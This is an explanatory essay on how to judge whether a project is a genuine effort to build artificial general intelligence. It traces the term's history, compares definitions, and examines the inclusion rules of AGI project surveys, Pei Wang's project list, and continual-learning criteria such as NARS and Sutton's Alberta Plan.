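# What counts as a genuine research effort toward artificial general intelligence

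## What AGI, narrow AI and capability scaling mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across a wide range of domains, usually at a human level or above. Narrow AI is built for one task or domain, such as playing chess. AGI has never had an agreed definition. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) noted that AI researchers dispute whether the term has a coherent meaning, even as large technology companies and governments base decisions on it.

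Many companies and research groups say they are building AGI. Some of them run an AGI effort, meaning organised research that aims to build such a system. Others may only be enlarging their existing models or stating an ambition. Telling these cases apart requires knowing some history and roughly how current systems work.

### The original aim

AI began with general intelligence as its goal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) outlined the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. Ten men would work for two months from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Their problems would include language, abstraction and self-improving machines, and John McCarthy and his co-authors expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

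The problems were much harder than that, and during the 1970s and 1980s most of the field moved to special-purpose systems. Nils Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) described a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one area of expertise and useless outside it. The standard example is the expert system, for which a "knowledge engineer" recorded what specialists knew in a form the program could use to reason its way to a diagnosis or recommendation. Edward Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) described programs that already performed at expert level in scientific and medical inference. Mark Stefik's *From Early Knowledge Systems to Distributed Intelligence* presents the movement as a reaction to earlier researchers, who had relied on search and clever inference in artificial settings such as chess and logic puzzles.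 Feigenbaum's side argued that a program's power came from its knowledge. Industry invested in the new systems. General research had less success with funders, at least in Britain, where a pessimistic official review in 1973 led the government to end support for AI at most universities.

Some of the founders disliked the change. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI". Some of the new definitions left humans to do exactly those parts of a task that a human-level program ought to do. Nilsson was gentler in *Routes to the Summit*. He compared the field to a climbing expedition that kept losing members because their equipment was so useful in the valleys, which stood for problems in biology, business and defence.

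### Where the name came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or planning a battle. Such systems did not need to be conscious or resemble a brain.

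The term spread from a different source. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds that Pei Wang and Peter Voss, who both contributed chapters, joined the discussion. The group learned of Gubrud's paper only later. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he still updates, dates it to 2006.

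A workshop with around 40 researchers followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said the event showed him how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet about because they feared for their reputations. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has run every year since. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, published for the 2026 edition, reports that over 500 people attend each year, in person and online.

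Goertzel openly acknowledged that one of his main goals in promoting the idea of AGI was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. His colleague Bruce Klein had tried to raise funds from investors without success, and concluded that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. Goertzel also wanted a community that was neutral about method, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one particular approach. So the people who popularised the term defined their field by what its members were trying to build, and left the method open.

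### A return to the goal, or an insult

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell gives a charitable account of why researchers adopted the term "AGI". Some computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s felt their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, with the chess machine Deep Blue as the famous example. They used the term to "try to get back to that original goal".

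Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the time and now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the term AGI as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work toward AGI and those whose more limited aims were supposedly frivolous. She also points out that many of these limited aims, such as game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

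There is some evidence for each of their views. Goertzel dropped "Real AI" because narrow AI is real too, and he avoided "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the people who built existing systems. He does not seem to have set out to belittle anyone. But Wang writes that for many AGI researchers the "G" distinguishes their work from problem-specific work that had "co-opted" the AI label, which is close to the attitude Bryson objects to.

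The quarrel over manners reflects a substantive disagreement. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" holds that building a system with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building a narrower one, and he says that most people around the AGI conferences worked from some version of it. If the hypothesis is right, a better chess program is not a step toward AGI, except by luck. Bryson's observation about games is evidence against a strong version, since methods clearly do cross over. It is weaker evidence about aims, because a researcher can contribute a great deal to AGI without ever having tried to build it, much as lens grinders contributed to microbiology.

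*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) revives a form of the complaint. It argues that focusing on AGI makes it harder for the research community to choose good goals, and lists "Normalized Exclusion" as one of six traps that it says talk of AGI makes worse.

The biggest change since 2006 is in the incentives for using the term AGI. Announcing an interest in AGI then put a researcher's reputation at risk, which gave listeners some reason to think the interest was sincere. Today the same announcement may help a company attract investors. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, also speaking to Scientific American, called AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

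### Language models, agents and scaling

Much of the current discussion of AGI is about large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

Training starts from random parameters. A program runs the model over text from websites, books and computer code, and at each position it computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens in a large run. Developers call this stage pre-training.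 Predicting the next word of a proof or a medical report well requires a fair amount of information about proofs and medicine, and the parameters come to encode it.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Automatic checks work well when a computer can run the code or verify the calculation. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains that better pre-training makes all the later steps easier because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it tries things.

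An agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, the software performs it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during this process. Information the agent gathers stays in the accumulated text or in files it writes.

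Capability scaling means improving models mainly by adding computing power, data and model size to known methods. A common rule of thumb for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. As developers raise *C* and divide it sensibly between size and data, the average penalty tends to fall along a smooth curve of roughly the form *L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*C*ᵇ. Here *L*₀ is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from smaller runs. A lab can thus forecast the penalty of a large model before paying for it. The curve does not directly tell anyone which skills the lower penalty will bring, and the scaling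 hypothesis, on which enlarging known methods is enough or nearly enough to reach AGI, is a much bigger claim than the curve.

Models can also use more compute to answer a question. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reported that on ARC-AGI, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in one that used more compute.

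These systems are hard to classify as either narrow or general AI. Goertzel describes a narrow system as one that a human usually has to reprogram after a small change of context or task, and a language model that drafts a contract and then debugs a program clearly does better than that. In 2023 he proposed calling such models "closed-scope", meaning that they are broader than any one person but confined to the kinds of task that already have examples on the internet. By 2026 Brockman was describing a physics problem that an OpenAI model solved in 12 hours after a physicist had worked on it for some time. Such results are hard to reconcile with a strict boundary around existing human knowledge.

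### A level of performance or a kind of mind

TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) gives two definitions of AGI that differ widely. OpenAI's sets a level of performance, referring to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's refers to a machine that can "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can", and adds that such AI aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the brain. This is closer to describing a kind of mind, one that can learn to do things it cannot do yet. Wang and Goertzel put that idea more sharply in 2007, writing that an AGI need only have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

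One system might be trained in advance to do ten thousand occupations well but be unable to learn another unless its makers retrained it. A second might start with about as much knowledge as a small child but be able to learn any occupation by practice. Only the first could satisfy OpenAI's wording on release, but the second fits Wang and Goertzel's description far better. A lab that wants the first system will sensibly spend its money on data, compute and expert demonstrations, while a lab that wants the second has to work on the ability to learn and may have nothing to sell for years.

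In his survey of the field, Wang also links the meaning of "general" to the choice of method. People who take it to mean able to solve every problem humans can solve tend to regard language models as the right path. If it means able to solve every computable problem, the natural candidate is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent, which nobody can run because its calculations are uncomputable. Wang's own system, NARS, fits a looser definition, in which the machine can try any problem it can represent but may not succeed.

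The performance reading of AGI has become more common, but the range of tasks it covers has narrowed. According to Science News, AGI at first implied physical tasks like making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed the meaning to tasks that a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. A robotics laboratory that was central to AGI under the older meaning is therefore optional under the newer one. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale from "No AI" to "Superhuman" that is explicitly based on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. The scale is practical for rating products but less helpful for deciding what a laboratory is trying to build, since very different research plans can produce the same score.

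### Is it AGI, is AGI the aim, and will it work?

People who argue about AGI often conflate three questions: whether a system is AGI, whether a project aims at AGI, and whether that project is likely to succeed.

Whether a system is AGI depends on both the system and the definition of AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* in which two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist conclude that, by reasonable standards, existing systems are already generally intelligent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also said that AGI is here, though R&D World notes that his standard was modest, requiring only an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Brockman puts OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regards language models as flawed imitators. These people are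 judging roughly the same technology, and much of their disagreement is about the standard.

Whether a project aims at AGI depends on what the people behind it are trying to build and whether the work they fund makes sense as a way of building it. This can be clear even when the status of every existing system is in dispute. People could still be trying to build AGI even if Gopnik were right that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", just as alchemists were trying to make gold even though they could not.

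Whether a project is likely to succeed is also separate from whether it aims at AGI. Wang lists several early projects that aimed at thinking machines and says that all of them failed, but their failure does not show that the aim was insincere. When Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, called large language models "an off-ramp" on the road to AGI, he was judging the method. A company can sincerely pursue AGI with a poor method, and it could in principle reach AGI while trying only to sell a better office assistant.

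An organisation's aim can also differ from that of one of its projects. Legg, who suggested the name AGI, co-founded DeepMind, but Wang leaves AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, out of a list of representative AGI projects because it was not clearly oriented to AGI.

Anyone who counts AGI projects must first decide which projects aim at AGI. Regulators of AGI development must do the same, because their rules have to cover projects that have not yet produced an AGI. Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible", and Mitchell warned that the choice of definition could change how policies apply. US federal documents that use the term "super intelligence" may be about ordinary narrow AI, because President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term, according to Nautilus' *How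 Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026).

A company can raise money under the name of AGI for long-term research into general learning or for the next version of a chatbot. Investors need to know which they are funding, because the risks differ. Contract partners may need an even more precise definition. If an agreement grants rights over "AGI research", or changes its terms when AGI arrives, someone will eventually have to say which of the company's projects those words cover.

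## How surveys decided which projects count

The fullest attempt to list every AGI effort comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank that studies threats to civilisation. Its researchers wanted the list because anyone who proposes a treaty or a safety standard for AGI needs to know how many projects it would have to cover, which countries they are in and whether they take safety seriously. Earlier surveys had mostly compared the technical designs of a few well-known projects. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find all of them and counted 45. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used a wider search and counted 72.

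These figures are out of date, because the later survey gathered most of its data between June and September 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule for including projects is still useful to study, because the researchers applied it to well over a hundred real candidates and explained many of their rejections.

### What a project had to do to count

In the 2020 survey, a project counted if it identified as AGI, or if it did research and development to build something "considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence, or superintelligence". It also had to have worked toward AGI at some point between 2018 and 2020.

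The "or" matters because not every project on the list is presented as an AGI project. ACT-R's developers at Carnegie Mellon University describe it as a theory of human cognition and a framework for simulating it. Blue Brain, in Lausanne, aimed to simulate a mouse brain in detail. Fitzgerald and colleagues treated computer emulations of brains as a type of AGI, so they included Blue Brain, which was one of the four largest projects on their list.

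The rule does not specify who has to consider something AGI, so in practice the authors decided, with help from earlier reviews of the field. They borrowed Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set" and told readers to treat the results as one of several possible interpretations.

They sorted every candidate into one of five groups:

- Active AGI projects, which had worked toward building AGI at some point in 2018–2020. These are the 72.
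- Inactive AGI projects, which had done so in 2015–2017 but not since, and about which the authors had new information. There were five.
- Other notable projects, of which there were 69. This group mixed defunct AGI projects with work on related hardware, tools or safety, and with narrow AI groups at large technology companies.
- Other projects, which described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. There were 39.
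- Projects that the authors thought not worth mentioning.

A project could contribute to AGI development and still not count. The Tianjic chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing was meant to stimulate AGI development, but the survey excluded it because it was hardware. The survey also excluded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe rather than building it, and the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which did basic neuroscience, although the line between basic neuroscience and simulating a mouse brain is not very sharp.

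The test for being active was lenient. A project counted as active if it had produced any visible update within the three-year window, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The update did not have to show progress, since a project might be doing its research in private. A project that had publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Uber AI Labs counted even though Uber had closed it during the pandemic. Astrum, a Canadian company that said it would achieve AGI within a decade, counted even though its founder had since taken a job elsewhere, possibly leaving it with no full-time staff.

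This leniency makes some sense for a policy survey, because research groups go quiet for long periods and missing a real project could be worse than listing a dead one. But the test mostly measures whether somebody maintains a public presence, so passing it is very weak evidence of research.

### Why 45 became 72

Very little of the 60 percent rise in the count between the two surveys came from growth in the number of active projects. The 2020 search added Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with suggestions from readers of the first survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues then used their findings to recount the projects that had been active in 2017.

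| | 2017, original search | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At least partly in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Small (about five full-time staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |

Of the 45 projects found in 2017, 33 were still active in 2020 and 12 had stopped. The wider 2020 search found another 25 that had existed in 2017, of which 24 were still active. That makes 57 of 70 still active, and 15 new projects bring the 2020 total to 72. The 2017 search methods alone would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than in 2017.

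The same caution applies to the apparent rush of private companies into the field. A second, wider search raised the count from 11 to 32, while change over three years raised it only from 32 to 39. Of the 29 private companies new to the 2020 survey, 14 were found through Crunchbase.

Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 25 were small and only two were medium-sized (roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff). Some of the smallest projects on the full list seemed to be one person's hobby. The 2020 survey suggested that the first survey might already have included all the larger projects, which seems likely, since large projects are easier to find.

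The total is therefore a poor measure of how much AGI research was going on. DeepMind counts as one project, and so does He4o, a GitHub project by a single programmer in China. The total also depends on how projects are divided. OpenCog and SingularityNET are listed separately although Goertzel led both, and so are Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which had the same founder and shared a research strategy. All of OpenAI's teams are counted together as one project.

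### The exception for deep learning

Fitzgerald and colleagues made one large exception to the rule. They left out projects that did only deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) or related work, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This exception matters more today than it did in 2020 because deep learning is the family of methods behind language models.

They had two reasons for not including all deep learning work. Experts disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI, and there were far too many projects to examine individually. Including them all would have swamped the results and shown only that many people were doing deep learning. They acknowledged that if these methods could lead to AGI, the real landscape would look very different from the one they had described.

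Because of the exception, a deep learning project could get onto the list only by calling itself AGI. A project that used other methods could also be included if the authors judged that it was building something that qualified. Suppose two labs train the same network on the same data at the same cost, but one lab's website gives its goal as AGI and the other's gives it as better software for hospitals. Only the first lab would count, regardless of the second lab's code or budget.

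The exception has some justification, because two labs can do the same work for different ends and the survey was meant to identify projects that were trying to build AGI. But it relies heavily on a statement of purpose that any lab can easily write. In 2020 the exception affected one part of a varied field. The leading general-purpose models are now all products of deep learning, so applying the same rule today would mean deciding nearly every important case by reading mission statements.

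Google is an example of what the exception could miss. The 2020 survey listed DeepMind, which Google owned, but left out Google Brain, the company's other well-known AI group, on the grounds that it focused on narrow AI, although its researchers had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI work. In 2017 Google researchers, several of them at Google Brain, had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Leaving out Google Brain is reasonable in a list of people who were trying to build AGI in 2020, but not in a list of places that AGI might come from.

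### How far to trust what a project calls itself

Self-description has advantages as a criterion. The people who run a project usually know what it is for, and anyone can check what they have said. The surveyor also does not have to decide whether their method will work, which is especially useful in a field where experts disagree about methods. If Fitzgerald and colleagues had counted only projects with promising designs, their list would have reflected their own technical opinions.

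The survey also contains some evidence against relying on it. It records each project's stated goals and takes them literally. Although 45 projects were at for-profit companies, only three projects on the whole list gave profit as a goal. Most of the companies said they wanted to benefit humanity. The survey disputes that only three projects wanted money, and warns that some projects might not be entirely honest in public.

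If companies are that selective in saying why they want AGI, they may also be selective in saying whether they are building it. A start-up looking for investors has a reason to claim to be building AGI, while a large company worried about regulators or bad publicity has a reason to avoid the term.

### Cases at the border

The appendices show how Fitzgerald and colleagues handled difficult candidates. One was Robust AI, a company led by Gary Marcus, the critic of language models. It said it was building an "industrial-grade cognitive engine" that would make robots flexible and "genuinely autonomous". They excluded it as "not explicitly AGI".

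The exception for deep learning does not obviously explain why Robust AI was left out, since the survey cites Marcus, among others, for the view that AGI needs other kinds of algorithm. Robust AI's goal does not seem too narrow either, since the list includes the Robot Brain Project, an open-source effort that aspired to be "a brain for any robot, doing anything". The list also includes Uber AI Labs, which had grown out of an earlier company of Marcus's and his ideas about AGI. It is hard to see what kept Robust AI out apart from its choice of words, which should not have been enough to exclude it under the second half of the rule.

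The Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab, which belonged to Google and NASA, is an easier case. The survey considered it because an AI company called 2AI had listed it as an AGI project, and some commentators thought quantum computers might be important for AGI. The survey found no sign that the lab was aiming at AGI and left it out. This seems right, because quantum computers might one day help with AGI as faster chips do, but that would not make everyone who builds them an AGI researcher.

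Programmers on GitHub can attach topic tags to their code, and a program called Checkers AI carried the tag for AGI. Taken literally, the survey's rule includes the program because it identifies as AGI. The survey listed it among the 39 projects with little to show, along with a collection of code that had the same tag and included a Tetris player. The survey evidently applied a stricter rule than the written one, under which a project had to call itself AGI and also show some work that fitted the description.

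Some companies showed little public evidence of work on AGI. Medsis, a medical technology firm, listed AGI in its Crunchbase description among the things its platform made possible. Sigmind, a computer vision firm, used its entry to promise the "holy grail" of AGI for practical engineering. Neither company mentioned AGI on its website. MetaQuants advertised an investment platform that used AGI, but the website listed in its entry did not work, and the survey found nothing else about it.

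Fitzgerald and colleagues allowed that some of these companies might be doing AGI research out of public view. They also suspected that some used the term to attract attention, for instance from search engines, and concluded that AGI might have become a valuable brand even for firms that were not working on it. A firm that mentions AGI on Crunchbase, which investors read, but not on its own website, which customers read, is probably not organising its research around AGI.

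It is harder to tell how much matching work was enough. Kimera, a company in Oregon, announced in 2016 that its assistant Nigel was the first AGI technology ready for commercial use, although press coverage compared it to Siri and Alexa. Nigel is one of the 72. AI Machine made a very similar claim for its assistant, LISA, which is among the 39. The appendix gives no specific reason for treating them differently.

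Large companies were also hard to classify. Tencent AI Lab did not list AGI among its research interests, but the survey included it, apparently because Tencent had reported that an agent that beat top players of the video game *Honor of Kings* would eventually help it toward AGI. The survey included Baidu Research because the lab had claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, though there was little current sign of that work. It excluded Salesforce because it found no AGI research there, even though the company's chief scientist reportedly hoped to build AGI.

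A research leader's desire to build AGI is arguably better evidence than a remark about a video game. Still, the Salesforce decision follows the sensible principle that an employee's ambition does not become an AGI effort until someone does research on it. The survey could have applied the same principle to Tencent.

### Wang's shorter list

Pei Wang lists a project as AGI research only if it is clearly oriented to AGI, is still very active, and has ample publications on technical details. He leaves out IBM's Watson and AlphaGo because they aren't clearly oriented to AGI, and he would probably leave out the *Honor of Kings* agent for the same reason. He excludes the robot project Cog and the reasoning system OSCAR because they are no longer very active, and many recent projects because they don't yet have enough technical publications.

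His list, last updated in February 2026, has only 13 entries. He chose them as examples to represent the field, so the list can't replace a later count, and leaving out a real project matters much less than it would have in the surveys. A project that publishes nothing also can't help a reader learn how AGI research works.

Wang also writes that an AGI project typically consists of a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model that expresses the theory in symbols or mathematics, and a program that carries out the model. His own system, NARS, has all three. The theory is that intelligence means coping with insufficient knowledge and resources. The model is a formal logic for reasoning under those conditions, and an open-source program called OpenNARS runs it.

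This description filters borderline cases much better than a keyword does. Nobody has suggested that the checkers program expresses a theory of intelligence, and MetaQuants had not published any of the three parts. The description also gives outsiders something specific to request from a lab, unlike the 2020 rule, which set no requirements for the content of the research.

It cannot be a strict requirement, though. The uncomputable AIXI is on Wang's list, and researchers have only written programs that approximate it.

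The most surprising entry is ChatGPT, which stands for all large language models because Wang considers them similar enough at this level of description. He classes it as an attempt to reproduce human behaviour with a single technique. It fits his own tests awkwardly. One of the two publications he lists for it is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company withheld the model's size, training data and training method. That is hardly "ample", although researchers elsewhere have published a great deal about language models in general.

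Orientation is a bigger problem because the test was supposed to identify projects by their aim, and ChatGPT's entry, if it covers all large language models, identifies them by technique. A bank that trains a small language model to sort customer complaints uses the same technique as OpenAI but has no interest in AGI. The entry would cover a larger model built for the same purpose.

The two lists otherwise agree quite well. Ten of Wang's 13 entries are also among the 72 projects of 2020. An eleventh, ChatGPT, did not exist yet, but OpenAI was on the list. Fitzgerald and colleagues had classed the remaining two, MicroPsi and SNePS, as inactive after the leader of MicroPsi moved to another job and the leaders of SNePS retired. Wang may know of later work on them. But "very active" is difficult to check without a time limit, whereas the three-year window gives a definite answer, even if it is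 sometimes too lenient.

### A lab that hides, and a lab that avoids the word

Fitzgerald and colleagues used only published information, most of it in English, so they would have missed any lab that was trying to build AGI in secret, even a well-funded one. They therefore called their total a lower bound. Six of the projects they found in 2020 had already been active in 2017 but had launched their websites later, so they guessed that about six active projects were still not publicly visible in 2020.

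That estimate is probably too low, because it is based only on projects that eventually went public. All six were small companies with something to sell. A large company or military agency that intended to stay silent would not have been included. For example, the survey searched carefully for an AGI project at Apple and found none, but noted the company's reputation for secrecy. That result is weaker evidence that no project exists than it would be for a company that publishes freely.

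A lab can be secretive about its work but open about its goal. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, was in "stealth mode" in 2020 but still said publicly that it was building AGI with a body, and the survey counted it. Since updates did not have to show progress, a lab with a real secret programme and a lab with nothing at all would both have passed. Both would fail Wang's tests until they published, so his tests avoid counting the empty lab but also exclude the real one.

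A lab that publishes its work but never uses the term AGI may or may not count under the 2020 rule, depending on its methods. Suppose it builds agents meant to learn any task a person can learn, and calls this adaptive software. If it works on a model of human cognition, as ACT-R does, the authors could still judge that it is building something that qualifies. But the exception excludes it if it uses deep learning, however general its agents become.

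This lab fares better under Wang's tests, because an outsider can judge its orientation from its papers. But the result depends heavily on who is judging. Wang says he used his own judgement to select and organise his material, and someone else could read the same papers and see an ordinary software company. Wang also relies partly on self-description, since he presents each project's goal in quotations from its own website.

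These failures would become serious if either rule became law. Under the 2020 rule, a deep learning lab could avoid regulation by deleting one term from its website while continuing the same research. Avoiding regulation under Wang's tests would be harder, but the lab could do it by ceasing to publish, which a regulator would not want to encourage.

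## Continuous operation and continual learning as a criterion

Some researchers think a general intelligence has to keep running and keep learning. By that criterion, a lab that trains a model, freezes it and sells access to it is not really working on AGI. These researchers would judge a lab by the design of its system, since its website and publication list show little about whether the system could ever be an AGI.

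### Four meanings of "always running"

Continuous operation means that a system keeps running and acting without anyone restarting it for each request. People use the idea for at least four different things:

- Uptime: the service is on day and night, as a web server is.
- Long unattended work: an agent pursues one task for hours or days without a person stepping in.
- Memory between sessions: the system saves notes or records and uses them in later tasks.
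- Lasting change to the model: experience alters the parameters themselves, so the model responds differently even when it has no notes to read.

Proponents of this criterion look for continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after initial training, without losing earlier skills. That improvement could come from memory, from changes to the model, or from both. Continuous operation alone is not treated as a mark of AGI, since a thermostat also runs continuously. Long unattended work is more impressive, but an agent can work through the night without any lasting improvement.

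*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, puts both in one formula:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ).

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *s* is what the system stores outside them, such as notes, *e* is new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns experience into changes in *θ* or *s*. If the parameters are frozen, *U* leaves *θ* unchanged and all learning has to happen in *s*. Much of the dispute about this criterion is over whether changes in *s* alone satisfy it.

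### Wang's definition and NARS

Pei Wang makes the most systematic argument for the criterion. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He used almost the same definition in his doctoral thesis, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), and designed NARS around it.

"Insufficient knowledge and resources" sets three requirements for a system. It must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory that it has to manage. It must work in real time, because a new task can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the later it comes. And it must be open, with no restrictions on what it can be told or asked to do, even if a new fact contradicts its beliefs or a new task is beyond its skills.

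For many tasks, a system in this position has no ready-made procedure, or none it can run with the resources available. It also can't be sure of finding the best answer. According to Wang, it is reasonable for the system to use past experience as a guide to the future and to keep revising as more experience comes in. This has to happen within the lifetime of a single system, so a population of programs that improves because somebody deletes the worst ones does not qualify. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past has still adapted, even if it fails because the future turns out to be very different.

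By Wang's definition, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability". A program that solves a million kinds of problem in a fixed way is therefore not intelligent, while one that performs badly at first but learns from its mistakes is. Wang accepts that the fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient when the environment hardly changes.

The argument depends on how often a general system would meet something new. A developer could try to supply so much knowledge in advance that few tasks are unfamiliar, which is roughly the idea behind large language models. Wang answers that the environment keeps changing, so new information may overturn any belief the system has. That is surely true of a system that runs for decades, but it is a weaker objection to one that its developers replace every few months.

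NARS shows what the definition looks like as a design. It stores statements and gives each one two numbers based on evidence. If *w* is the amount of relevant evidence and *w*⁺ the part that supports the statement, then

frequency = *w*⁺/*w* and confidence = *w*/(*w* + *k*),

where *k* is a constant, usually 1. After seeing ten ravens, nine of them black, the system would believe that ravens are black with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.91. After a hundred ravens, ninety of them black, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be 0.99. New evidence can always shift a belief, because confidence never reaches 1.

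The system works on many tasks at once and divides its time among them according to priorities that depend on experience. It builds each solution from small inference steps that it chooses as it goes. Its beliefs and priorities change over time, although its rules of inference do not, so the same question can later get a different answer by a different route.

Peter Voss, who took part in the discussion that produced the name AGI, reached a similar view from a more commercial direction. In 2023 he and his co-author Jovanovic listed the cognitive abilities they thought a system needs in order to adapt and learn on its own as people do, and argued that purely statistical methods were unlikely to provide them. They complained that there was little focused work, even though several large efforts, most notably DeepMind, were "nominally" working on AGI. Their use of "nominally" implies that a lab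 must work on the listed abilities to count as making a genuine AGI effort.

### Sutton's agents that never stop learning

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has a detailed research plan for building such a system. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps toward long-lived agents that learn from ordinary experience. Sutton called the plan "a direct run" at the prize of understanding intelligence, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022).

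The plan's central rule is "temporal uniformity", which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment the same way. There is no training period. If the agent learns at all, it learns on every time step, and the same goes for planning and building new concepts. The basic agent has four parts: one summarises what has happened so far, one chooses actions, one estimates future reward, and one predicts what the world will do next. All four can learn while the agent is acting.

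The early steps are deliberately small. Step 1 studies a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, while the right answers slowly drift. Its learning rule is

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ × (error) × *x*ᵢ.

Unusually, every weight has its own step size *α*ᵢ, which the system must learn along with the weight. Step sizes control how fast a system replaces what it knows, so they matter much more to an agent that never stops training. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after deployment, notes that two standard optimisers, RMSProp and Adam, were unsuitable for adapting step sizes even in a simple continual problem.

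Step 11 is an architecture called Oak, now usually written OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving plus a condition for stopping. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a five-part cycle for creating new abstractions. Suppose a household robot constructs a feature that amounts to "the door is open". It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true and learns an option that does so. It then learns a model of what usually happens when it uses the option, so it can plan with "open the door" as a single move instead of hundreds of motor commands. The agent keeps checking which features, options and models are useful, and replaces the ones that aren't.

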